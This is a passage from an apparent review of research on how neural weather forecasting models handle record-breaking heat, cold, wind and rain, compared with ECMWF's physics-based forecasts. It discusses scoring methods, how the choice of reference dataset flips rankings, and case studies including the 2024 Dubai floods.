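where m is the normal temperature for the time of year. Suppose that the forecast error σ_N is 1 °C and that temperature varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 4 °C. The fraction is then 1/16. On a day 12 °C above normal, a perfect conditional mean is 0.75 °C too low, and each further degree adds only 0.06 °C. A forecast stuck at a ceiling loses a full degree for each further degree. Real temperatures do not follow this model exactly, but a slope close to one at short lead times would be hard to explain by averaging.

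Possible outcomes spread apart as a forecast reaches further ahead, so averaging over them should suppress more records at ten days than at two. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid and counted how often each model forecast a record.

| Model | Heat, 2 days | Heat, 10 days | Cold, 2 days | Cold, 10 days | Wind, 2 days | Wind, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
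| HRES | 5,489 | 4,874 | 1,066 | 914 | 4,438 | 4,681 |
| GraphCast | 3,888 | 1,966 | 562 | 1,159 | 1,210 | 681 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 4,100 | 561 | 460 | 1,344 | 1,452 |
| FuXi | 4,616 | 1,158 | 694 | 19 | 1,096 | 38 |

FuXi almost stopped forecasting cold and wind records at ten days, as one would expect from averaging. But Pangu-Weather barely changed, and GraphCast forecast twice as many cold records, so averaging does not fully explain the results for every model.

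Averaging also fails to explain why HRES did better. If HRES were one random draw from the same distribution, it would have no advantage on observed records, as in the rain example. Wessel and colleagues say HRES led because a single physical run does not shrink toward the mean. But such a run should lie above the ensemble mean only about half the time, and HRES did so in more than 80% of heat records.

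Something else must therefore separate HRES from the other forecasts. HRES may have better information about the next day or two. It also has a finer grid than the ensemble had in 2022, and the reference data in these comparisons often came from HRES.

### Information hidden in muted forecasts

A forecast can be useful even if its values are too mild. Suppose a model never forecasts more than 36 °C at some place, but a forecast of 36 °C there usually precedes temperatures of 38 to 41 °C. A forecaster who knows this can still issue a good warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of usefulness in the 2020 forecasts of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES.

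Biegert and colleagues had 702 forecasts for each grid point and lead time. Their method turns each forecast into a probability distribution, under the rule that a higher forecast must never imply a lower chance of exceeding any value. Among all sets of distributions that obey this rule, it picks the one with the best average CRPS. They then scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using the local record as the threshold. Because the method corrects any consistent understatement, a model is not penalized for being too mild.

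GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time, from one day to ten. The four models ranked almost the same for records as for ordinary weather. These scores used ERA5 as the reference. When Biegert and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis instead, with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from it, GraphCast still generally led. Pangu-Weather led mainly for wind and low-pressure records.

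The method shows how good a forecast could be after an ideal correction. Nobody could have made that correction in advance, because it is fitted to the same 702 outcomes that it is scored on. Biegert and colleagues therefore also fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, for Pangu-Weather and HRES. The ranking mostly held at the 99th percentile. The test failed for records because the fitted distributions contain only values that have already occurred, so they assign zero probability to a new record and every model gets the same score.

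The differences between the models were also small. For values above the 99th percentile, Biegert and colleagues tested each combination of place, variable and lead time separately, and in 93.5% of them no model was significantly better than all the others.

A follow-up on records in 2022, with Zhang as a co-author, comes closest to reconciling the two sides. It compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, using the same starting and reference data for all. HRES scored best on observed records alone. It was also best at short lead times on the recalibrated score over all cases, but was no longer consistently ahead. It was worst at longer lead times on Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error. The neural models' errors were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. Biegert and colleagues attribute the changes in ranking mainly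 to poor calibration, and much less to differences in how well the models distinguish a coming record from ordinary weather.

### Four neural ensembles beyond the record

Zhang and colleagues did not test any neural ensembles, but two papers from October 2026 did. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS ensemble, over land in 2022. The four were WeatherNext 2, an operational system from Google; ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, research models on a 1.5° grid, with cells about 170 km across at the equator; and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast.

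The thresholds start at the ERA5 records for 1979 to 2021 and rise in steps measured in local standard deviations of a month's highest value from year to year. The table shows how much lower the neural ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was than the IFS ensemble's for 48-hour forecasts.

| Extreme | Observed records | Improvement at the record | Observed cases 2 standard deviations beyond it | Improvement there |
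|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four ensembles | 5,129 | 18 to 34% | 28 | 55 to 62% |
| Cold, all four ensembles | 1,665 | 34 to 41% | 203 | 20 to 42% |
| Wind, all except GenCast-mini | 2,971 | 16 to 19% | 200 | positive |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 2,971 | −29% | 200 | −37% |

Most of the growing advantage for heat came from cases in which no record fell, so it is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it appears. At the record threshold, these cases accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement and 54 to 58% of the improvement for the other three ensembles. At two standard deviations beyond the record, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini scored worse than the IFS ensemble on the 28 cases in which the threshold was exceeded. They scored better overall because they gave less probability to such extreme records when none occurred.

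Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but it is different from forecasting record-breaking heat. The skill score also depends on the reference forecast, the IFS ensemble, which forecast heat this extreme more than eight times as often as it occurred. Part of the rise from 18–34% to 55–62% may therefore come from the IFS ensemble getting worse.

Cold extremes give better evidence that neural ensembles can forecast beyond local records. All four outperformed the IFS ensemble on the 203 observed cold extremes that were two standard deviations beyond the record. WeatherNext 2's average score on these cases was 0.379 °C, compared with 0.737 °C for the IFS ensemble. Many of the cases probably belong to the same few cold spells, so they are weaker evidence than 203 independent cases would be.

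The advantage shrank with lead time. At ten days, it was 2 to 10% for heat records and 9 to 17% for cold records. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% behind the IFS ensemble on the most extreme winds at ten days. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the ensemble on wind at every level of extremity and every lead time.

### Records above every ensemble member

Wessel and colleagues ran a simpler test on two operational neural ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational form of GenCast. For each heat record broken in 2022, they checked whether any ensemble member reached it. They used a much finer grid, about 28 km, and lead times from 12 hours to five days. All the ensembles started from ECMWF's operational analyses.

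Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. With 50 members, about 2% of all observations should be higher than the highest member, and the share is larger among observations selected for being extreme. The records that the neural ensembles missed are therefore not necessarily evidence of a flaw. These ensembles have a few more members than the IFS ensemble, but not enough to explain why they missed so many fewer records.

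Much of that gap comes from a known weakness of the IFS ensemble, whose members produce near-surface forecasts that are too similar. Weather services usually correct this statistically before they issue a forecast. When Wessel and colleagues did so by fitting a normal distribution to past errors at each grid cell, the corrected ensemble missed only 9 to 16% of records, partly because it forecast too many records, which a miss rate does not penalize.

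The Brier score also counts false alarms. For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the raw IFS ensemble, WeatherGen 21% better and the corrected IFS ensemble 14% better. The neural ensembles still led on this fairer measure, but by a much smaller margin than on miss rates. Wessel and colleagues say that neural models may still be limited in how well they extrapolate, but that this does not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

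### One physics-based ensemble, two verdicts

The two papers seem to contradict each other about the IFS ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that it forecast deep heat records far too often, with a ratio of forecasts to observations of 8.31. Wessel and colleagues report that it forecast heat records too rarely, with a ratio of observations to forecasts of 1.48. The table divides forecasts by observations for both papers, so 1 is unbiased and higher values mean too many forecast records.

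| Ensemble | Heat records, 72 hours ahead (Wessel and colleagues) | Heat 2 standard deviations beyond the record, 48 hours ahead (Van Velthoven and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | 0.68 | 8.31 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| WeatherGen | 1.04 to 1.06 | – |
| ArchesWeatherGen | – | 0.64 |
| U-Cast | – | 2.22 |
| GenCast-mini | – | 2.52 |

The two tests disagree about the IFS ensemble. In one, it forecast about two thirds as many records as occurred, and in the other, eight times as many deep records.

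The difference in reference data cannot explain this. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5, while Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0, the state from which each HRES forecast starts. Changing the reference changes the number of observed events but not the forecasts. On the coarser grid, HRES-fc0 contains 21 deep heat cases and ERA5 contains 28, so using HRES-fc0 would raise the ratio from 8.31 to about 11.

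The depth of the records is a better candidate explanation. The first test counts every broken record, while the second counts only records broken by a wide margin. An ensemble can produce too few ordinary records because its members lie too close together, and still produce too many deep ones if its climate is warmer than ERA5's in some places. A fixed offset matters more the further out the threshold is. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, a warm offset of half a standard deviation multiplies the chance of passing a threshold 3 standard deviations out by 4.6, and one 5 standard deviations out by 12. Van Velthoven and colleagues suspect that part of the growing heat advantage comes from a mismatch between the ensemble's climate and ERA5's. With only 28 observed cases, one more heatwave could also have changed the ratio considerably.

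The time of day also matters. Wessel and colleagues defined records separately for each hour, so an unusually warm night can count as a record. Their 72-hour forecasts were for nighttime over 63.5% of the land area, and the IFS ensemble was much better calibrated by day. Van Velthoven and colleagues took one record per month from midnight and noon values (in universal time) together, a record that warm nights rarely break. The two figures therefore describe different events, and neither measures how well the IFS ensemble performs in general.

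### Why rankings flip with the reference data

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both use the IFS to fill the gaps between instruments, but ERA5 uses an older version on a grid of about 31 km, while HRES-fc0 uses a newer one on a grid of about 9 km. The two disagree most over mountains and coasts, where the finer grid captures more of the terrain. Averaged over 2022, HRES-fc0 was also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and warmer over parts of the Arctic. On the fine grid, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

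A neural forecaster trained on ERA5 reproduces ERA5's climate, while HRES stays close to the climate of its own starting state. Van Velthoven and colleagues show the effect of this difference in their rerun of the 2020 test. The table gives the root-mean-square error in °C for temperature 48 hours ahead. The two rows in each pair use the same forecasts and cases but different references.

| Cases | Reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
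|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| All | HRES-fc0 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records in ERA5 | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat records in ERA5 | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Every neural model beats HRES when scored against ERA5, on records as well as ordinary days, but HRES beats all of them when scored against HRES-fc0. If the difference between the two datasets is unrelated to the forecast errors, the top two rows imply that it is around 1 °C, about as large as a good two-day forecast error. The choice of dataset should matter most at short lead times, when forecast errors are small, and Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap there.

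In their main test, they scored each model against its own reference, as is customary, using ERA5 for the neural models and HRES-fc0 for HRES. The rerun with these references reproduces their ranking, with errors on heat records of 1.16 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast. Their check with a single reference used HRES-fc0, which also favors HRES. Scoring every model against ERA5 reverses the ranking for temperature, but that choice favors the neural models.

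The results for wind depend less on the choice of reference data. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with every combination, so the finding of Zhang and colleagues holds up better for wind. This result still depends on which cases are scored. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records in 2020, while ERA5 contains 2,676, and scoring only the observed records leaves out its false alarms. When HRES and a neural model both forecast a wind record, the neural model was closer to ERA5.

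The ensembles' scores also depend on the reference dataset. Against HRES-fc0, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 had average errors 43 to 61% larger than the IFS ensemble's for temperature 48 hours ahead, while WeatherNext 2, which Google fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, did 31% better. Conversely, Wessel and colleagues found that the operational models WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their advantage on records when scored against ERA5, and that the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score at 72 hours. For deep heat, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the neural ensembles kept most of their advantage when scored against HRES-fc0.

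Scoring forecasts against weather stations can avoid this problem, although both reference datasets draw on station measurements and stations are unevenly spread. Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts at 5,778 stations, defining records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and by 19% at 84 hours. It and WeatherGen missed 50 to 52% of station records entirely, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS ensemble. Such misses are far more common at stations than on the grid, probably because a station measures one spot while a grid cell averages over many square kilometers. This is the strongest evidence so far that neural ensembles forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble, but the advantage is clearly smaller than in the comparison with HRES-fc0.

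### Local records and global training data

All these tests define a record by the history of one place, although a global model's training data may include similar weather elsewhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the same threshold can be farther from one model's training data than from another's. GenCast-mini was trained on data up to 2018 and WeatherNext 2 on data up to 2021, so the same record may be farther from GenCast-mini's training data.

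Zhang and colleagues found that the neural models underestimated heat records to a similar degree in the tropics, the subtropics and the higher latitudes. If this happened because the records fall outside the range of the whole archive, we would expect the errors to be largest in the hottest places, where no hotter region could have supplied examples. The similar errors across latitudes fit better with averaging, or with a ceiling that the network has learned separately for each place.

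A direct test would sort broken records by whether the archive contains similar weather elsewhere, with comparable temperatures, soil moisture and pressure patterns, and compare the errors in the two groups. None of these studies did this, though the FourCastNet experiment came closer by removing strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data.

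## Single events studied closely

Tests on thousands of records can rank forecasters, but they don't show how a model handled a particular storm. In a case study, researchers can check whether the model got the storm's location and timing right, and whether its winds, moisture and rain were consistent with one another. They can also look for similar weather in the training data, as researchers did for the 2024 Dubai floods.

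### Why a single event cannot rank models

Researchers usually choose a case because something extreme happened, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. In *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this and point to a second selection effect that works against physics-based models. Disasters may do more damage when the official forecast was poor, and those forecasts came from physics-based models. A list of damaging events may therefore include too many of those models' failures.

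Pasche and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with HRES on three events and got three different results:

- In the North American winter storm of February 2021, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast wind chill in Texas much better than HRES.
- In the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, HRES had smaller errors across the region for the first six and a half days.
- In the humid heatwave of April 2023, the neural models understated the danger over Bangladesh more than HRES did. None of them forecast humidity near the ground, so the team had to use humidity at a higher level.

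Results for the same storm can also vary by model. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which Aurora matched the American physics-based model GFS one day ahead of the Texas freeze but did increasingly worse than GFS as the lead time grew to seven days.

A study of a few events can also favor the weaker model by chance. Suppose one model gives the better forecast in 60% of extreme events. If a researcher picks five independent events at random, there is a 32% chance that the other model will do better in at least three of them.

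*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global neural forecasters, includes case studies but treats them as anecdotal evidence. Case studies are more useful for showing how a forecast goes wrong. For the Texas storm, Pasche and colleagues plotted errors by start date and by the date being forecast. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather tended to do badly on particular days, regardless of when the forecast started. HRES tended to do badly in forecasts from particular start dates, which suggests that a poor estimate of the initial state spoiled the whole forecast.

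### Dubai, April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*) examines how neural models forecast this storm.

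The table shows the peak rainfall values from the 2025 version, measured over 12 hours and averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city.

| Source | Peak 12-hour rain around Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5, April 2024 | 60 mm |
| Highest value in ERA5, 1979 to 2021 | 33 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |

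Eight days before the storm, GraphCast forecast more rain than the region had received in the training data. Its five-day forecast was off by at most 12 hours in timing, and its rainfall total for 15 to 18 April was about 15% too low. The 2026 version added AIFS, which also forecast the event up to eight days ahead.

FuXi's one-day forecast also exceeded 33 mm, so neither model was limited to the local record. Sun and colleagues attribute FuXi's low five-day forecast mainly to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail (spectral bias), and rainfall patterns consist largely of fine detail. FuXi's developers also trained it to reduce errors at longer lead times, which rewards smooth forecasts.

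This successful forecast is unlikely to come from a tendency to forecast extreme rain too often, because Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast and FuXi both produced too little very heavy rain in their daily forecasts for April 2024, in the tropics and at 20°N to 50°N.

The case has two other limits. Sun and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, which can miss the highest rainfall totals, so the result does not show that GraphCast could have forecast the amounts measured at stations. They also note that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the event fairly accurately. The storm may have been unusually predictable, in which case the average of possible outcomes would have been close to what happened.

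### The search for similar storms

The Dubai storm formed around a pool of low pressure over the Persian Gulf, with strong southerly winds carrying moist air toward the city. Sun and colleagues compared these conditions with the region's history and found that the pressure was well within its usual range. Wind and humidity about 1.5 km above the ground were high, but neither was unprecedented individually. Their combination was new, and it brought more moisture north than at any time in the region's training data. The storm therefore lay outside the local data under the joint-distribution definition.

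To look for similar storms elsewhere, Sun and colleagues used software that follows low-pressure centers through ERA5 every three hours. They searched 20°N to 50°N and kept storms that met three conditions:

- The storm occurred between November and April.
- No tropical cyclone was within 500 km of its center.
- More than 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours somewhere within 1,500 km of its center.

The training data contained many such storms, the wettest with 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. Their average pressure, wind and rain patterns closely resembled those of the Dubai storm. They also had the combination of wind and humidity that was new to Dubai.

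Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast forecast the Dubai rain through translocation, meaning that it learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. They contrast this with extrapolation, or learning from weaker storms in the same region, though the two can occur together. The FourCastNet experiment makes translocation more plausible, because its models forecast strong cyclones in an ocean basin where their training data contained none.

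However, the search shows only that GraphCast could have learned from these storms. Its conditions are also broad, requiring heavy rain and a winter storm but not, for example, a desert climate or a pool of low pressure like the one over the Gulf.

### Did GraphCast learn from them?

Sun and colleagues looked for evidence inside the model. They calculated

∂P/∂X,

where P is GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast at the wettest grid point near Dubai and X is the input state. This measures how much the forecast would change if the input changed slightly at each place. The forecast depended mostly on nearby conditions, but distant points from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had some influence. Sun and colleagues argue that this global reach allowed GraphCast to learn about Dubai's rain from storms elsewhere.

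This evidence is weak because the calculation shows which parts of the current weather map the forecast uses, not which past storms shaped the network. GraphCast applies the same learned functions at every grid point, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts the parameters that later calculate Dubai's rain, even if the Dubai forecast ignores the current weather in Florida. A network that used only nearby conditions could therefore also translocate. The strongest jet-stream winds travel only about 2,200 km in six hours, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a wide reach may encourage a network to learn spurious relationships.

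In a more direct test in the 2026 version, Sun and colleagues continued training GraphCast on data from 2008 to 2017 but capped rain in the similar storms at 15 mm per six hours everywhere outside a small area around Dubai. This substantially changed how much rain the model forecast between 20°N and 50°N but had little effect in the tropics, where heavy rain has different causes. GraphCast therefore seems to learn rain separately for different types of weather, as translocation requires.

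But the cap keeps the strong storms in the training data and falsely teaches the model that they never bring more than 30 mm in 12 hours. This would also reduce the accuracy of a model that had worked out a general rule from weaker storms around the world. The test can therefore show that the model uses what it learns in one region to forecast in others, but not whether it needed examples as strong as the Dubai storm.

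Sun and colleagues also tested GraphCast on the five wettest similar storms anywhere from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Its five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. They conclude that extrapolation is unlikely to explain the Dubai forecast, since the model struggles even with rare storms inside its training range. They add that smoothing may have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

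Sun and colleagues chose the five storms by how much rain fell, so the forecaster's dilemma makes them poor evidence on extrapolation. But the storms show that similar weather in the training data is not enough for an accurate five-day forecast of rainfall amounts.

Three kinds of results would count against translocation:

- **Retraining.** Researchers could train GraphCast from random values without the strong storms outside the Dubai region. If it still forecast well over 33 mm for Dubai, it would not have needed them. Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive.
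- **Records without analogues.** Suppose models forecast local rain records equally well whether or not similar storms occurred elsewhere. Translocation would then explain little.
- **Different types of storm.** If capping rain in tropical cyclones damaged the Dubai forecast as much as capping winter storms, the resemblance between storms would not matter much.

### The Pacific Northwest heatwave, June 2021

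In late June 2021, temperatures reached 49.6 °C in Canada, 4.6 °C above the previous national record, and more than 1,400 people died in the heatwave. Pasche and colleagues first examined the grid cells closest to Vancouver, Seattle and Portland. Near the peak, every model's error reached at least twice the typical error of a ten-day HRES forecast, and four times in Portland. FourCastNet did worst. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES had errors of similar size, though Pasche and colleagues judged this by eye from plots.

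They then calculated the error across the whole region from 27 to 29 June, the peak of the heatwave, and compared it with the error from 20 June to 10 July 2022, when the region had no extreme heat. In 2022, the best neural models had smaller errors than HRES. During the heatwave, HRES had smaller errors than all three neural models for the first six and a half days of the forecast. Beyond a week, the neural models' errors were up to three times as large as in 2022, and HRES's errors were up to twice as large.

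Pasche and colleagues suggest that the neural models may have extrapolated poorly. They scored the neural models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting state, which can favor HRES at short lead times. But they used the same scoring for 2022, so this alone does not explain why the ranking reversed. The neural models' averaging over possible outcomes explains some of the shortfall several days ahead, but less a day or two ahead. The test covers only three days in one region, so it is suggestive at best.

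The neural models forecast the sharp cooling after the peak more accurately than HRES did. Some Pangu-Weather forecasts predicted unusual heat over too large an area, which doesn't fit the idea that neural models always underestimate extremes.

Another experiment suggests that the starting conditions contributed to the error. *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) describes how Vonich and Hakim searched for the initial state from which GraphCast would best reproduce the heatwave. Starting from that state instead of ERA5 cut its ten-day error by 85%. GraphCast can therefore produce something close to the heatwave, so its network did not limit it to much lower temperatures.

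The search for a better starting state used the observed outcome, so the result was not a real forecast. The adjusted starting state may also have compensated for errors in the network itself. The experiment shows that GraphCast could have forecast the event much better from a different starting state, but not that better observations would have led forecasters to that state.

### Henan's rain and a cold front in the United States

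In July 2021, Zhengzhou, in China's Henan province, received 201.9 mm of rain in one hour, a record for mainland China. Messori and colleagues summarize a comparison by Li and Zhao (2026) of GraphCast, FuXi and HRES for this event. Both neural models captured the large-scale setting, including Typhoon In-Fa and the moist air converging on the region. GraphCast also forecast the location of the rain better than HRES and, when started a few days ahead, how the rain developed over time. But it forecast too little total rain and was less accurate than HRES on the total, even when the forecast started as the rain began.

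GraphCast could not have forecast the hourly record because it produces six-hour totals on a grid of about 28 km. It was also trained on rainfall from ERA5, which can miss the heaviest rain. Its low totals may therefore be due to its grid and training data rather than an inability to forecast unfamiliar weather, but this event alone cannot show which.

A cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 raises a similar problem. In parts of Wyoming and Nebraska, the temperature fell by more than 22 °C in less than an hour (National Weather Service, 2022). *A big chill* (Schumacher, Mazurek and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop of 13.8 °C in ten seconds at a measuring tower in Colorado.

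Three to four days ahead, neural models forecast the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the neural models did not reproduce the front's extreme temperature contrast. High-resolution physics-based forecasts produced a sharper front, though still weaker than the real one. A physics-based simulation that Schumacher and colleagues ran on a 600 m grid still moved the front too slowly, but it showed that the front behaved like a density current, in which heavy cold air flows beneath warmer air and forms a raised head at its leading edge.

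If the front moved at 15 m/s, the ten-second fall in temperature took place over about 150 m. A global neural model with grid cells 28 km wide, almost 200 times that distance, could not represent the contrast even if its training archive contained hundreds of such fronts, so missing it is not evidence that the model failed to extrapolate.

The neural models' better timing of this front may not be evidence that they represent the physics better. According to Messori and colleagues, Schumacher and colleagues speculate that the neural models had learned the typical speed of fronts, which happened to be closer to this front's speed than the physics-based forecasts were. One could test this on unusually slow fronts, which neural models should move too fast if the explanation is right.

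### Rare patterns that broke no records

Weather can be unfamiliar without setting a record. Forecasts for several weeks ahead provide two examples.

*Learning and Dynamical Models for Sub-seasonal Climate Forecasting* (He, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared machine-learning and physics-based forecasts for the western United States before models such as GraphCast existed. The machine-learning models did better on average, but most of their worst forecasts came during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well, according to Messori and colleagues.

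Even a good forecast of the conditional mean has its largest errors in unusual weather, so the bad forecasts alone do not show that the models had too few examples of cold waves in training. The physics-based results are more informative because they show that the cold waves were at least partly predictable and that the machine-learning models missed some of the available signal.

Zhu and Dai (2026) studied FuXi-S2S, a version of FuXi for longer forecasts. Messori and colleagues report that the model forecast cold events in Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, further than physics-based systems could. It did worse on an event with an atypical atmospheric circulation that had few analogues, or similar past cases, in its training data. This is the clearest case in which a lack of analogues, rather than a record value, coincided with a poor forecast. But it is a single event, and an atypical circulation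 may be harder to forecast for other reasons.

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | What was unprecedented | Similar weather in the training data | What the neural or other machine-learning models got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai rain, April 2024 | 12-hour rain almost twice the regional maximum | many storms elsewhere, some much wetter | location and timing; GraphCast also came close on the amount | FuXi's amount five days ahead |
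| Pacific Northwest heat, June 2021 | Canada's record broken by 4.6 °C | scarce, according to Pasche and colleagues | similar to HRES in three cities; cooling after the peak | larger regional errors than HRES up to 6.5 days ahead |
| Henan rain, July 2021 | hourly rain record for mainland China | unclear | large-scale setting; GraphCast also did well on location | total rain too low |
| US cold front, December 2022 | record falls in temperature over several hours | many fronts, but probably few this sharp | timing and location three to four days ahead | extreme temperature contrast |
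| Cold waves in the western United States | no record needed | unclear | average performance over all weather | most of the worst forecasts |
| Eurasian cold event | circulation was atypical, not unprecedented | few | other cold events three to four weeks ahead | less skill for this event |

The Dubai case and the Eurasian cold event fit the idea that models forecast rare weather better when their training data contain analogues. But the two cases also differ in the model, the type of weather and the lead time, and any of these could explain the difference in forecast quality.
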